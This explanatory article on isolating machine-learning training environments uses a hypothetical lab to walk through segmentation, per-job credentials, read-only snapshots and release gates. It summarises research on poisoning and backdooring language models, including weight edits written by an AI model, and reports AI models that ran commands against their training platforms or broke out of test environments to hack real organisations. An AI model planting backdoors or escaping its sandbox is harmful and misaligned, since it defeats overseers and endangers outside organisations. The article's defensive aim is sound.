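# Isolating machine-learning training environments: segmentation, containers and sandboxes

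## What is a machine-learning development environment, and who might tamper with it?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from weights, which are numbers that a computer has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer has written. During training, a job repeatedly reads examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. A development environment is the set of machines, storage, tools and accounts that people use to prepare data, train models and run experiments. Production is the set of systems that offer the finished model to its users.

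Isolation limits what can pass between these systems, and between the parts of each one. Segmentation divides them into zones and allows only listed connections and permissions between zones. Containers and other sandboxes restrict what a program running on a single machine can reach or change. Both are meant to keep a mistake or an attack in one place from altering data, weights or the live service elsewhere.

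### The path of one model

A hypothetical laboratory of a dozen people trains a coding assistant, a language model that writes and corrects computer programs. Its systems have seven parts, which the model passes through in roughly this order.

1. The notebook is where a researcher works by hand. It is an interactive page that mixes notes with short pieces of code and shows each result beneath the code that produced it. The code runs on one of the laboratory's servers, under the researcher's own account. Here the researcher opens the raw data (public code, plus bug reports and source files that customers have agreed to share) and tries out ways of cleaning it.
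2. Scratch storage is a shared disk for half-finished work. Everyone in the laboratory can write to it, and nobody keeps a record of what lies there.
3. The dataset store holds the cleaned data in numbered versions, with duplicates and broken files gone and everything in one format.
4. The training job reads one version of the dataset and updates the weights. It runs on a cluster, a group of servers with graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do very many calculations at once) and a fast network between them.
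5. The checkpoint store receives a copy of the weights and of the training state every few hours. Such a copy is a checkpoint. If a server fails, the job resumes from the latest one.
6. The registry is the catalogue of finished models. A researcher picks the best checkpoint, tests it, and enters it under a version number with notes on the data and code behind it.
7. The production service loads an approved version from the registry and answers customers' requests.

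The laboratory controls two steps on this path more tightly than the rest. A dataset enters the dataset store only after a check, and a model goes from the registry to the production service only after an approval. These controlled steps are called promotion gates. The gate before a release usually combines automated performance tests with human review, according to *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the automated pipelines that carry models from data to deployment.

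If the laboratory trains its next model on the questions that customers typed into the current one, people outside the company are writing part of the training data. In its guidance on assessing the security of AI systems, Microsoft advises developers to treat such material as new data and not to trust it as much as an approved dataset.

### How this differs from ordinary software development

A team writing an ordinary payroll program can test it on made-up employees and keep the real records in production, so its development machines hold little worth stealing except the source code. A machine-learning team generally needs real data during development, because a model trained on made-up data learns made-up patterns. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer security community, lists the presence of real and typically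 sensitive data first among the peculiarities of machine-learning development. ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, already asks organisations to separate development, test and production. OWASP argues that this only partly solves the problem when the sensitive data is in the development environment, so it recommends further separation inside that environment. In the invented laboratory, the notebook has access to customers' source files, some of which probably contain passwords that a customer's programmer forgot to remove.

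Microsoft recommends that development accounts have no access to production databases, and vice versa. It adds that some data may be unsuitable to move into a development environment, in which case the research has to take place in a secure environment between development and production.

The second difference is time. A software company can often rebuild its program from source in minutes, so an engineer who doubts the result can build it again and compare. A large training run can occupy a cluster for weeks. If the laboratory's run lasts three weeks and saves a checkpoint every four hours, it writes 126 checkpoints, most of them at night or at weekends, and the job needs permission to write to storage throughout. Anyone who wants to check the result by repeating the run must pay for the cluster again and may still get slightly different numbers.

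Another risk comes from packages, the bundles of ready-made code that other people publish. Ordinary developers install them too, but OWASP notes that in machine learning, data-processing libraries and even the training framework run in the development environment, so a malicious component there could gain access to training data or weights. Researchers also change their tools often because their work involves constant experimentation. An earlier edition of OWASP's *Development-time threats* identifies notebooks as the weak spot, because data scientists install packages there directly and the checks that a company applies to its other software typically do not scan them. That edition is a couple of years old and some companies have surely closed the gap, but the habit is hard to change without slowing research down.

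Finally, the product itself is hard to review. When a programmer changes ordinary software, a colleague can read the changed lines and ask about them. Model weights can't be reviewed this way. Every training step may alter all of them, so a legitimate update and a malicious one both look like one large file of numbers replacing another; in OWASP's words, the parameters "make no sense to the human eye". Reviewing the training code helps, and Microsoft asks for it, but correct code run on altered data still produces an altered model. Datasets pose a milder version of the same problem. They change constantly for good reasons, and *Machine learning principles*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that this makes hostile changes hard to tell from legitimate ones.

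These differences also make it risky to postpone security until a project succeeds. Much machine-learning work begins as a loosely run experiment, and the NCSC warns that starting in a less secure research environment can create vulnerabilities that are hard to remove once the team wants to turn the experiment into a product. In the laboratory's case, every later model may build on a checkpoint from the early, careless weeks.

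### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers usually sort harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or takes information without permission. Integrity means that no person or program changes anything without permission. Availability means that systems keep working for the people who need them.

An intruder with access to the checkpoint store can breach either confidentiality or integrity. Copying the newest checkpoint breaches confidentiality, because the laboratory has lost something valuable even though its model behaves exactly as before. An intruder who replaces the checkpoint with an altered one breaches integrity without taking any data, and the laboratory goes on to train, test and perhaps sell the altered model.

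Defences against theft often do little against tampering, and vice versa. Encrypting stored files protects them from a thief who steals the disk, but it does not stop a program that legitimately holds the key from writing bad data. Blocking outgoing network traffic makes it harder to steal model weights, but it does not prevent changes made from inside the environment. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes) can be used to detect a replaced checkpoint, provided the attacker cannot reach the reference copy of the hash, but it does not keep the checkpoint secret. A training job must read the dataset but does not need to write to it, so removing its write permission protects the data's integrity but not its confidentiality.

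The main concern here is integrity. The model is created in the development environment, so an unnoticed change there passes through the normal release process and reaches production with the laboratory's approval. The NCSC similarly says that development infrastructure needs particular care because a compromise at this stage can affect the system throughout its life. Confidentiality also matters where it affects integrity, as it often does, because an attacker who reads a password can then use it to change a dataset.

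### Five sources of tampering

Tampering can come from an outside intruder, a malicious package or model file, an insider, another tenant on the same hardware, or the trained model itself when it can run code. These sources differ mostly in the access they start with. An intruder has to gain access, an insider already has an account, and a package runs with the permissions of whoever installed it.

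Outside intruders are the most familiar threat. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* describes the ShadowRay attacks of September 2023, in which weak authentication allowed attackers to seize computing resources and take data. An intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. The survey also covers work by IBM's X-Force security team on widely used commercial platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, where an attacker with valid credentials could steal or poison training data.

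An intruder can also attack the server that runs a model. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the security firm Eclypsium showed that someone on the right internal network, with access to the small computers that manage data-centre servers, could change a running model's weights in memory in less than a minute. The attack works only if certain security settings are off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of everything in the scenarios and that strong memory protections block the route, which is compatible with Eclypsium's finding. For the laboratory, the attack mainly concerns the production service, where the weights in memory could be altered even if the model file is clean.

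A researcher can let an attacker in by downloading and running a malicious package or model file that looks useful. *Towards Secure MLOps* includes a 2022 case in which shared notebooks on Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, contained harmful scripts. Model files can contain malicious code or tampered weights. The NCSC points out that attackers can exploit the way programs save and load a model without changing how the model behaves. Researchers at the firm ProjectDiscovery instead altered the weights of Alibaba's freely downloadable model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They needed a public dataset and a rented GPU, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia, in a joint paper that the same article covers, therefore advise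 companies to establish where a model file came from before they test how it behaves.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model, a rare case of insider tampering confirmed by the company itself. Posts on Chinese social media claimed up to $10 million in damage, but ByteDance called reports of losses in the tens of millions and of 8,000 affected GPUs seriously exaggerated and said its commercial projects and large models were unharmed (Rogelberg, 2024). A month later it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. If the allegations are true, the interference went on for weeks, and he didn't need to break in because his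 job already gave him access.

Insiders need not be employees. People who label training data shape the model directly, and where a company cannot vet them, the NCSC suggests splitting the dataset so that no single labeller has access to all of it. Isolation also limits the damage from honest mistakes, which will be far more common in the laboratory than sabotage. For example, a cleaning script pointed at the wrong folder can overwrite an entire dataset.

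Tampering can also come from a stranger who rents the same machine. A tenant is a user, team or customer who shares hardware or services with others, and cloud companies sometimes let several tenants take turns on one GPU. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that sharing a GPU can be enough to tamper with another tenant's model. They used a form of Rowhammer, a known type of attack that accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. On an Nvidia A6000 they produced up to eight flips, and tampering with models this way cut accuracy by as much as 80%. A single flip can be enough if it hits the part of a weight that sets its order of magnitude, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

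The attack works only if the attacker's data and the victim's are in the same bank of the GPU's memory, and the researchers report success on only one type of card, the A6000. Nvidia responded by urging customers to turn on error-correcting memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack poses little risk to a laboratory that owns its servers and trusts all its users, but one that rents a share of a GPU by the hour has reason to find out who else is using it.

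The last source of tampering is the model itself, where training lets it act. Much of today's training for coding and computer use is reinforcement learning in which the model writes commands, a machine executes them, and a program scores the outcome. These commands run inside the development environment, close to the systems that update the model's weights. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the agent model ROME by the team that trained it, reports that a firewall flagged unauthorised activity from the training servers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of training sessions that found commands aimed at the surrounding platform instead of the task in 25 environments. In one of these, a security exercise, such commands appeared in 23 of 146 sessions. The audit found no case in which a model obtained credentials.

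The better-known incidents happened during testing rather than training. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists several from that summer, including OpenAI's announcement in July that its system had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face while it was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked real organisations. Critics in the industry blame many of these events on lapses by the companies that set up the tests, and for several of them that seems right. Such lapses are also a reason to take the boundary seriously, since a model that issues thousands of commands an hour will eventually come across a misconfigured setting. Whether a command is intentional matters little for protecting the laboratory's checkpoint store, because an accidental deletion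 loses the same data as a deliberate one.

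## What can be changed from inside a training environment, and would anyone notice?

An intruder, a malicious package or a colleague with a grudge can change only what their account or program has permission to write to. In the hypothetical laboratory, a researcher's account can write to the scratch disk and the training job's code, and the training job can write to the checkpoint store. Reinforcement learning adds another target, the grader, which is the program that scores the model's attempts. A change to any of these can affect the model's weights.

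| Target | Write permission needed | What the change does to the model | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The scratch disk or an outside source before the promotion gate; the dataset store after it | Lowers its accuracy, or plants a backdoor and leaves accuracy alone | Before the gate, tracing documents to their source; after it, comparing the dataset's hash with the one recorded at approval |
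| Training code and settings | The code repository, the settings file, or the packaged software from which the job starts | Anything from a failed run to training on other data or towards another goal | Review by a second person; comparing the code that ran with the code that passed review |
| Checkpoints | The checkpoint store | Ruins the weights or plants a backdoor, with no trace in data or code | Comparing the file with a hash taken when the job saved it |
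| Graders | The grader's program, its tests or answers, or the scores it records | Teaches the model whatever the altered grader rewards | Scoring saved attempts again with a clean copy of the grader |

Standard performance tests are absent from the last column because a well-made backdoor barely affects them.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Crude poisoning is fairly easy to notice. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which covers small image classifiers, flipping labels (marking a shirt as a shoe, say) visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors were harder to notice. They worked on at least 96% of the images that contained the trigger, but changed accuracy on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits by no more than about one percentage point.

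In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns from general text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three repetitions of every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

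The attack aimed to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is, token by token. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200.

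Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the dataset would hold about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have roughly a one in sixty chance of finding a poisoned one. An automated filter would do much better in this case, because random gibberish is easy to spot.

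The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

People often quote the figure of 250 without its conditions. In its summary of the work, Anthropic stresses that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. Later experiments with more harmful behaviours needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent (a model that issues commands) to send the user's credentials away once the system date reached a chosen year, without mentioning it in its reply. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with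 fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where these made up 49% of the data. From about 1,000, backdoors became common. The absolute number of poisoned examples mattered again, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

Their runs also show that an engineer would see little sign of the backdoor. Four runs with the same data mixture finished within 0.007 of one another in training loss, the error figure that people watch during a run, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Three other checks did find the backdoor. One screened each command before it ran. It caught every malicious command, though these were all identical, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. Another raised the randomness of the model's output until the hidden behaviour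 appeared. The third compared the weights with those of a model trained by the same recipe on clean data, which a laboratory can do for its own models if it has clean data and can pay for a second run.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a similarly severe behaviour during pretraining, in which a trigger made the model download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix, so a filter for gibberish would have missed them. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 500,000 documents, the backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model fired at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Smaller models were less susceptible, at 51.9% and 13.1%. With a rarer, artificial trigger the backdoor was much weaker,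 and with only 2,500 documents it fired on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Whether a backdoor works can also depend on the model, for reasons nobody has explained. In *ToxScreen* (2026), an attack that made models misclassify text succeeded 100% of the time or nearly so on models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that Llama model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that switched off refusals.

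The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies, but it is small enough for one person with write permission to supply. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only post text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it. They treat the fine-tuning data as safe because companies usually curate it privately. Someone inside the development environment can break that assumption by writing directly to the smaller fine-tuning dataset after the filters have run.

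### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Before release, a pretrained model typically goes through fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's preferences and reinforcement learning. If these stages erased hidden behaviour, earlier tampering would matter less.

The evidence is mixed on whether clean training removes a backdoor. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that clean safety training did not remove them, and that larger models were more likely to keep them. They added the backdoors after pretraining, so their work did not show what happens to backdoors introduced during pretraining. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that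 depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test later stages of training.

Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during pretraining survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which it would later work. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, and the backdoor then appeared. Inspecting only the pretrained model could therefore have given false reassurance. The poisoned models also performed about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining, averaging 58.5% against 58.3%.

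These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Hu and colleagues say they could not afford to test the effect at production scale. Even so, a laboratory that discovers poisoned data would be unwise to rely on further training to clean the model. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning, if the laboratory has kept one and can tell when the poisoned data was added.

### Code and settings

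A training job runs whatever code and settings are in place when it starts. The settings are usually in a short file that names the dataset version, the length of the run and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Someone who can edit this file can change the training data without access to the dataset store, by changing one line to point the job at a different folder. A large error stops the run within minutes. A slightly wrong learning rate may only make the model a little worse, and researchers are used to disappointing runs.

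The case of the ByteDance intern, discussed earlier, is the best documented of this kind. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that he worked on the commercialisation technology team, which develops the company's advertising technology, and that ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024, about two months before the public heard of it. Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports ByteDance's statement of 19 October, which said he had interfered with his own team's training task. ByteDance also informed his university and industry associations, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, which calls the details scant. Rumours online blamed malware connected with Hugging Face.

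The tampering took place within his own team, so a wall between teams would not have prevented it. If ByteDance's account of altered code in June and July is right, the missing separation was between working on a project's code and changing what its training job runs. If a second person had been required to approve each change before it reached the job, a colleague would have seen the alterations. A record of which code each run used would have helped the team trace the damage sooner. TechNode's report on the dismissal similarly described weak security management in the company's training processes and noted that interns often hold critical roles.

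In the second case, the attacker doesn't need to work at the company. Many training jobs and model services start from a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, sometimes including the model itself. Servers fetch these images from a container registry, an online store that is separate from the laboratory's catalogue of finished models. The security company Trend Micro contributed a case study (AML.CS0028) to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It describes how an attacker who reaches a model's development pipeline through cloud and container infrastructure could poison the model. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed on the internet, twice as many as in 2023. Of these, 70% accepted new uploads, so an outsider could have put a tampered model in them. The registries held 1,453 AI models.

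Trend Micro says it based the case on a real attack but names no victim. The count of exposed registries does not establish how many supplied a working product, but it does show that they fail to separate the right to fetch an image from the right to publish one. A server that runs a model only needs to fetch. If the registry grants both rights to anyone who can connect, a stranger on the internet can change the model just as its developers can. A server that requests an image by its cryptographic hash, instead of by name, would reject a substitute.

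### Edited weights

An attacker with write permission to the checkpoint store can change a model without touching its training data or code. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) traces direct weight editing to 2022, when Meng and colleagues changed particular behaviours of a language model without retraining it, and Hong and colleagues built backdoors by hand. In 2024, Li and colleagues developed a method for writing backdoors into language models. These techniques required specialist skill.

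That requirement is weakening. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of several trained models and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. Astra could not run the models, see examples from their tasks or calculate the adjustments that training would make, but its backdoors worked on every test input that contained the trigger. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the edit changed six parameters. In a language model of about half a billion parameters that sorted news articles, it changed 119,300, or 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. All five language models tested as editors succeeded on the digit reader, but only Astra succeeded on all three kinds of network. Sorting news into four categories is much simpler than controlling a large coding assistant, but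 a coding agent that can write to a checkpoint store may already be able to do subtle damage there.

Comparing a checkpoint's hash with one recorded earlier exposes even a six-parameter edit, but only if someone does it before the file goes back into use. Once the laboratory's job resumes from an edited checkpoint, the next few steps will probably change millions of other parameters, and comparing one checkpoint with the next will no longer single out the edit. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model on clean data, more than 99.99% of its parameters changed. The laboratory's job would have to record a hash for each of its 126 checkpoints in an append-only log and check the hash at every restart. This does not help if the attacker already controls the job, since the recorded hash would then match the tampered file.

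### Model files that run code

A model file can also give an attacker write access they did not have. To save a model, a program must serialise it, or turn the objects in its memory into a file. Python's pickle format, for years the default in the widely used training framework PyTorch, stores instructions for rebuilding those objects. The instructions can call other functions on the computer, including ones that delete files or copy passwords, and they run with the permissions of whoever loads the file. If a researcher in the laboratory opens a malicious download in a notebook, its code can write to everything the researcher can. A replaced checkpoint could do the same with the training job's permissions when the job next resumes.

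The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, advises organisations to use model file formats that cannot carry executable code and to load files in a mode that accepts only weights. One such format, safetensors, stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. The agency says these measures rarely have significant downsides. Scanning files for malicious code is a weaker substitute. The agency cites 2025 research in which malicious model files reached popular sharing sites without setting off their security checks.

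Safer formats prevent attackers from hiding code in the weights file itself, but a model often comes with installation scripts or programs that prepare its input, and the agency warns that attackers can hide code there as well. The framework that reads the file may also have flaws. Nor does a safe format prevent changes to the weights' values, so Astra's edited weights would load normally from a safetensors file. Many of the models that Trend Micro found in exposed registries were in ONNX, a format that describes a model as a series of mathematical operations rather than a program to run, but anyone who could upload to the registry could still replace them. Checksums and digital signatures help against replacement, but the agency points out that they verify a file only against its source, so the check passes if the publisher's copy was already poisoned.

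### Graders

Training makes the model repeat whatever the grader scores highly in its rollouts (its attempts at tasks). Suppose the laboratory's grader runs tests on each program the coding assistant writes. If someone alters it to give full marks to any program that finishes without an error message, the assistant will learn to write programs that suppress error messages. The change could be in the grader's code, the tests or the file of recorded scores. Graders are harder to protect than datasets because the model's own commands may run close to all three.

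Altered grading can also look like successful training, because engineers hope to see the average reward rise and an overly generous grader makes it rise faster. Rescoring a sample of saved rollouts with a clean copy of the grader, kept elsewhere, would reveal the difference in scores.

There is less published evidence on tampered graders than on poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that they could plant a backdoor by poisoning the human preference data used to train a reward model, which is a learned grader. Pallakonda and colleagues gave agents that already had a backdoor a second stage of reinforcement learning, with a reward that favoured the hidden command when the trigger was present and penalised it otherwise. At the model's normal settings, this changed the attack's success by at most 0.2 percentage points. When they raised the randomness of the output, the smaller model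 issued the hidden command on ordinary requests in 0.66% of cases instead of 1.28%, a difference within the variation between runs. Neither experiment shows what an altered scoring program could do to a clean model.

A developer can also inspect the rewards directly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, describes an oversight process that checked a representative sample of the company's post-training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat also flagged nothing. That is mildly reassuring about the existing reviews, though a sample can easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples. The roadmap also sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical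 AI development work and using AI systems to search them for signs that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have manipulated training.

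## How does segmentation stop a break-in from reaching data, weights and production?

Segmentation limits a break-in by removing the connections and permissions that each part of a development environment does not need. We can see the effect by counting the parts an intruder could affect in a diagram of the hypothetical laboratory. An arrow runs from A to B if whoever controls A can change what B stores, runs or produces without anyone's approval. An intruder who controls one part can affect every part reachable from it by following the arrows.

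### The laboratory without internal boundaries

The drawing has ten parts: the notebook, scratch storage, the dataset store, the repository for training code and settings, the registry, the production service, two training jobs (A and B) that run at the same time, and a set of checkpoints for each job.

In a flat design, all ten sit on one network, and every researcher and job uses the same account, which can write to all the storage and control the cluster. The production service loads whichever model the registry lists as approved. The laboratory's promotion gates are only an agreement among researchers to ask for a check before adding a dataset or releasing a model, and the account lets them do either without one.

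Suppose a malicious package takes over a notebook. Through the shared account, the intruder can directly change eight other parts: scratch storage, the code, the dataset store, both jobs, both sets of checkpoints and the registry. By listing an altered model as approved in the registry, the intruder also reaches the production service, which makes all nine other parts. In this laboratory it makes no difference where the break-in happens. From job A, for example, the intruder can directly change seven parts and reach production through the registry. The intruder can also reach the notebook through scratch storage, because researchers open files from there and a malicious file runs with their permissions.

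The count measures how far a change can spread, but it is a weaker measure of how much control the intruder has over the systems the change reaches. For example, someone who can alter only a dataset can influence the weights that job B writes but can't make job B do anything else.

### Zones and the connections between them

The segmented laboratory has four zones. The notebook and scratch storage form the experiment zone, where researchers may install packages and break things. The two jobs run in the training zone. The storage zone holds the code repository, the dataset store, both sets of checkpoints and the registry. The production zone holds only the service that answers customers.

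Supercomputer centres, which also share expensive machines among many projects, have a similar layout. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223, divides such a system into four zones. One holds the computing machines and another the storage. Users sign in and move data through an access zone, which faces the outside networks. Administrators configure everything else from a management zone. The layout adapts security measures from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023), and AWS has published instructions for building it in its cloud. Guo and colleagues call it a conceptual guide, not a checklist. It has no production zone, so a company that sells its AI models has to add one.

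The ten-part drawing of the hypothetical laboratory leaves out its administrators. Anyone who controls their accounts can rewrite the rules and so reach every part. Segmentation cannot remove that access, but it can block notebooks and jobs from reaching the administrators' tools.

Between the zones, a firewall rejects every connection that is not on a list. Ten parts make 90 ordered pairs, and the laboratory's work needs 12 of them:

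- The notebook reads and writes scratch storage, reads the dataset store and both sets of checkpoints, and sends proposed changes to the code repository (five connections).
- Each job reads the dataset store and the code repository and writes to its own checkpoints (three connections per job).
- The production service reads the registry (one connection).

The gates also need a few connections, as does the scheduler, the program that starts jobs on the cluster. Traffic to the internet and to package mirrors is harder to restrict because researchers constantly need new packages. Inside the laboratory, the list of allowed connections is short enough for one person to read. If an engineer adds a server and forgets to write a rule for it, the server doesn't work, so someone notices the mistake. In the flat network, the same server would work and stay open to everyone.

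Network rules control which machines can connect, but they do little to control what happens over a permitted connection. Jobs A and B probably save their checkpoints to the same storage server, so a rule that lets job A save its checkpoints also lets it connect to the server that holds job B's.

Guo and colleagues explain that most file systems common on supercomputers leave access control to the operating system of each machine that connects to them. A rogue machine that connects therefore has complete control of all the data in the file system, and may gain privileges in other zones. They add that administrators cannot effectively separate this storage from the computers it supports. A laboratory that keeps its approved datasets on such a system therefore has little real separation between training and storage. The datasets would be safer behind a storage service that checks every request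 itself.

Shared services create a similar gap. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on MLflow, a tool many teams use to record experiments and catalogue models. Attackers used a critical flaw to make the server send requests to internal addresses and steal credentials. Because such requests come from the MLflow server, a firewall that trusts the server lets them through. Each service that many zones share adds paths that the list of connections doesn't show.

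### Identities, snapshots and checkpoints

To close these gaps, the storage service has to identify which job each request comes from. When the scheduler starts job A, it issues a credential that names the run, lists what the run may do and expires after, say, an hour. The scheduler renews the credential while the job runs. Job A's credential allows the job to read version 14 of the dataset and one version of the code, and to add files to the folder for run A. The storage service checks the credential on every request and refuses anything the credential doesn't allow.

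A short-lived credential for each job replaces the shared password, which works for everything and stays valid until somebody changes it. An intruder who copies job A's credential has job A's narrow permissions for an hour, but one who stays inside the job also gets the renewals. The short lifetime therefore protects mainly against credentials that leak into logs, notebooks and old settings files.

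The datasets become snapshots that notebooks and jobs can read but nobody can alter. A correction creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. When the gate admits a dataset, it records the snapshot's hash, and each job checks the data against that hash before it starts. A cleaning script pointed at the wrong folder fails with an error instead of changing the data. Snapshots don't remove poisoned examples that were in the data before the gate admitted it.

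Checkpoints need a different rule, because the job has to write them. Job A may create new files in its own folder but may not overwrite or delete any. If an intruder takes over job A after checkpoint 80, they cannot change the first 80 checkpoints or reach job B's folder. They can still write a bad checkpoint 81, and the job will resume from it if a server fails. The laboratory then has to go back to checkpoint 80, which it can do only if it can tell when the break-in began.

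The rule complicates storage. If each checkpoint takes 500 gigabytes, all 126 take 63 terabytes, and training jobs usually delete old files to save space. In the segmented laboratory, a separate program with its own identity deletes old checkpoints instead, for example keeping only one a day after the first week.

Attackers have begun to make tools for cases where a compromised program can overwrite everything. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes a program that encrypts files so that its operator can demand payment for the key. It targets about 180 file types, including common checkpoint and weight formats and two common formats for training data. It cannot copy files out, so a laboratory with untouched snapshots and checkpoints would lose little. The security company Sysdig saw the program in a single session, on a server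 running an application-building tool called Langflow. That is evidence that someone considers such files worth attacking, but not of how common the attacks are. Read-only permissions would have failed if the files had been on the compromised machine itself, because whoever controls a machine can override the permissions it enforces.

### Counting again

In the segmented laboratory, an intruder in the notebook can change only scratch storage. The dataset snapshots are read-only, the code repository accepts only proposed changes, and the notebook has no connection to the registry or to production. An intruder in job A can change only that job's checkpoints. In both cases, segmentation reduces the number of things the intruder can change from nine to one.

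| Starting point | Flat design | Segmented design, without anyone's approval | Segmented design, if every gate approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | 9 of 9 | 1 (scratch storage) | 9 |
| Training job A | 9 of 9 | 1 (its own checkpoints) | 3 (its own checkpoints, the registry, production) |

The low counts depend on details that are easy to get wrong. If job A saves its checkpoints in the pickle format, which can carry code, there is a new arrow to the notebook where researchers open them, and job A's count rises to three. The count also rises to three if job B starts from one of job A's checkpoints, a common way to save computing time, because the change then spreads to job B and its checkpoints. The laboratory can prevent the first problem with a weights-only file format, and the second by sending the borrowed checkpoint through a gate.

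### The path that remains through the gates

The last column of the table shows what segmentation leaves open. Researchers need to change the model, so there has to be a route from the notebook to production. An intruder in the notebook can follow it by proposing a dataset or a code change. If the reviewer accepts the change, it enters both jobs and their checkpoints. If the release gate then accepts one of those checkpoints, the checkpoint goes into the registry and on to customers. Unlike in the flat design, every route from the notebook to the weights passes through one gate, and every route to production passes through two.

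A release might go through the gate as follows.

1. A researcher names a checkpoint. The gate, a program with its own identity, copies the file directly from the checkpoint store, so the file never passes through the notebook.
2. The gate computes the hash of its copy and compares it with the hash that a separate log received when the job saved the file.
3. Automated tests run on the copy, on machines that neither the notebook nor the job can reach.
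4. A second researcher reads the results, along with the code version and the dataset hash, and approves or refuses.
5. The gate signs the hash and adds the model and its signature to the registry, where only the gate can write.
6. The production service checks the signature and loads the model.

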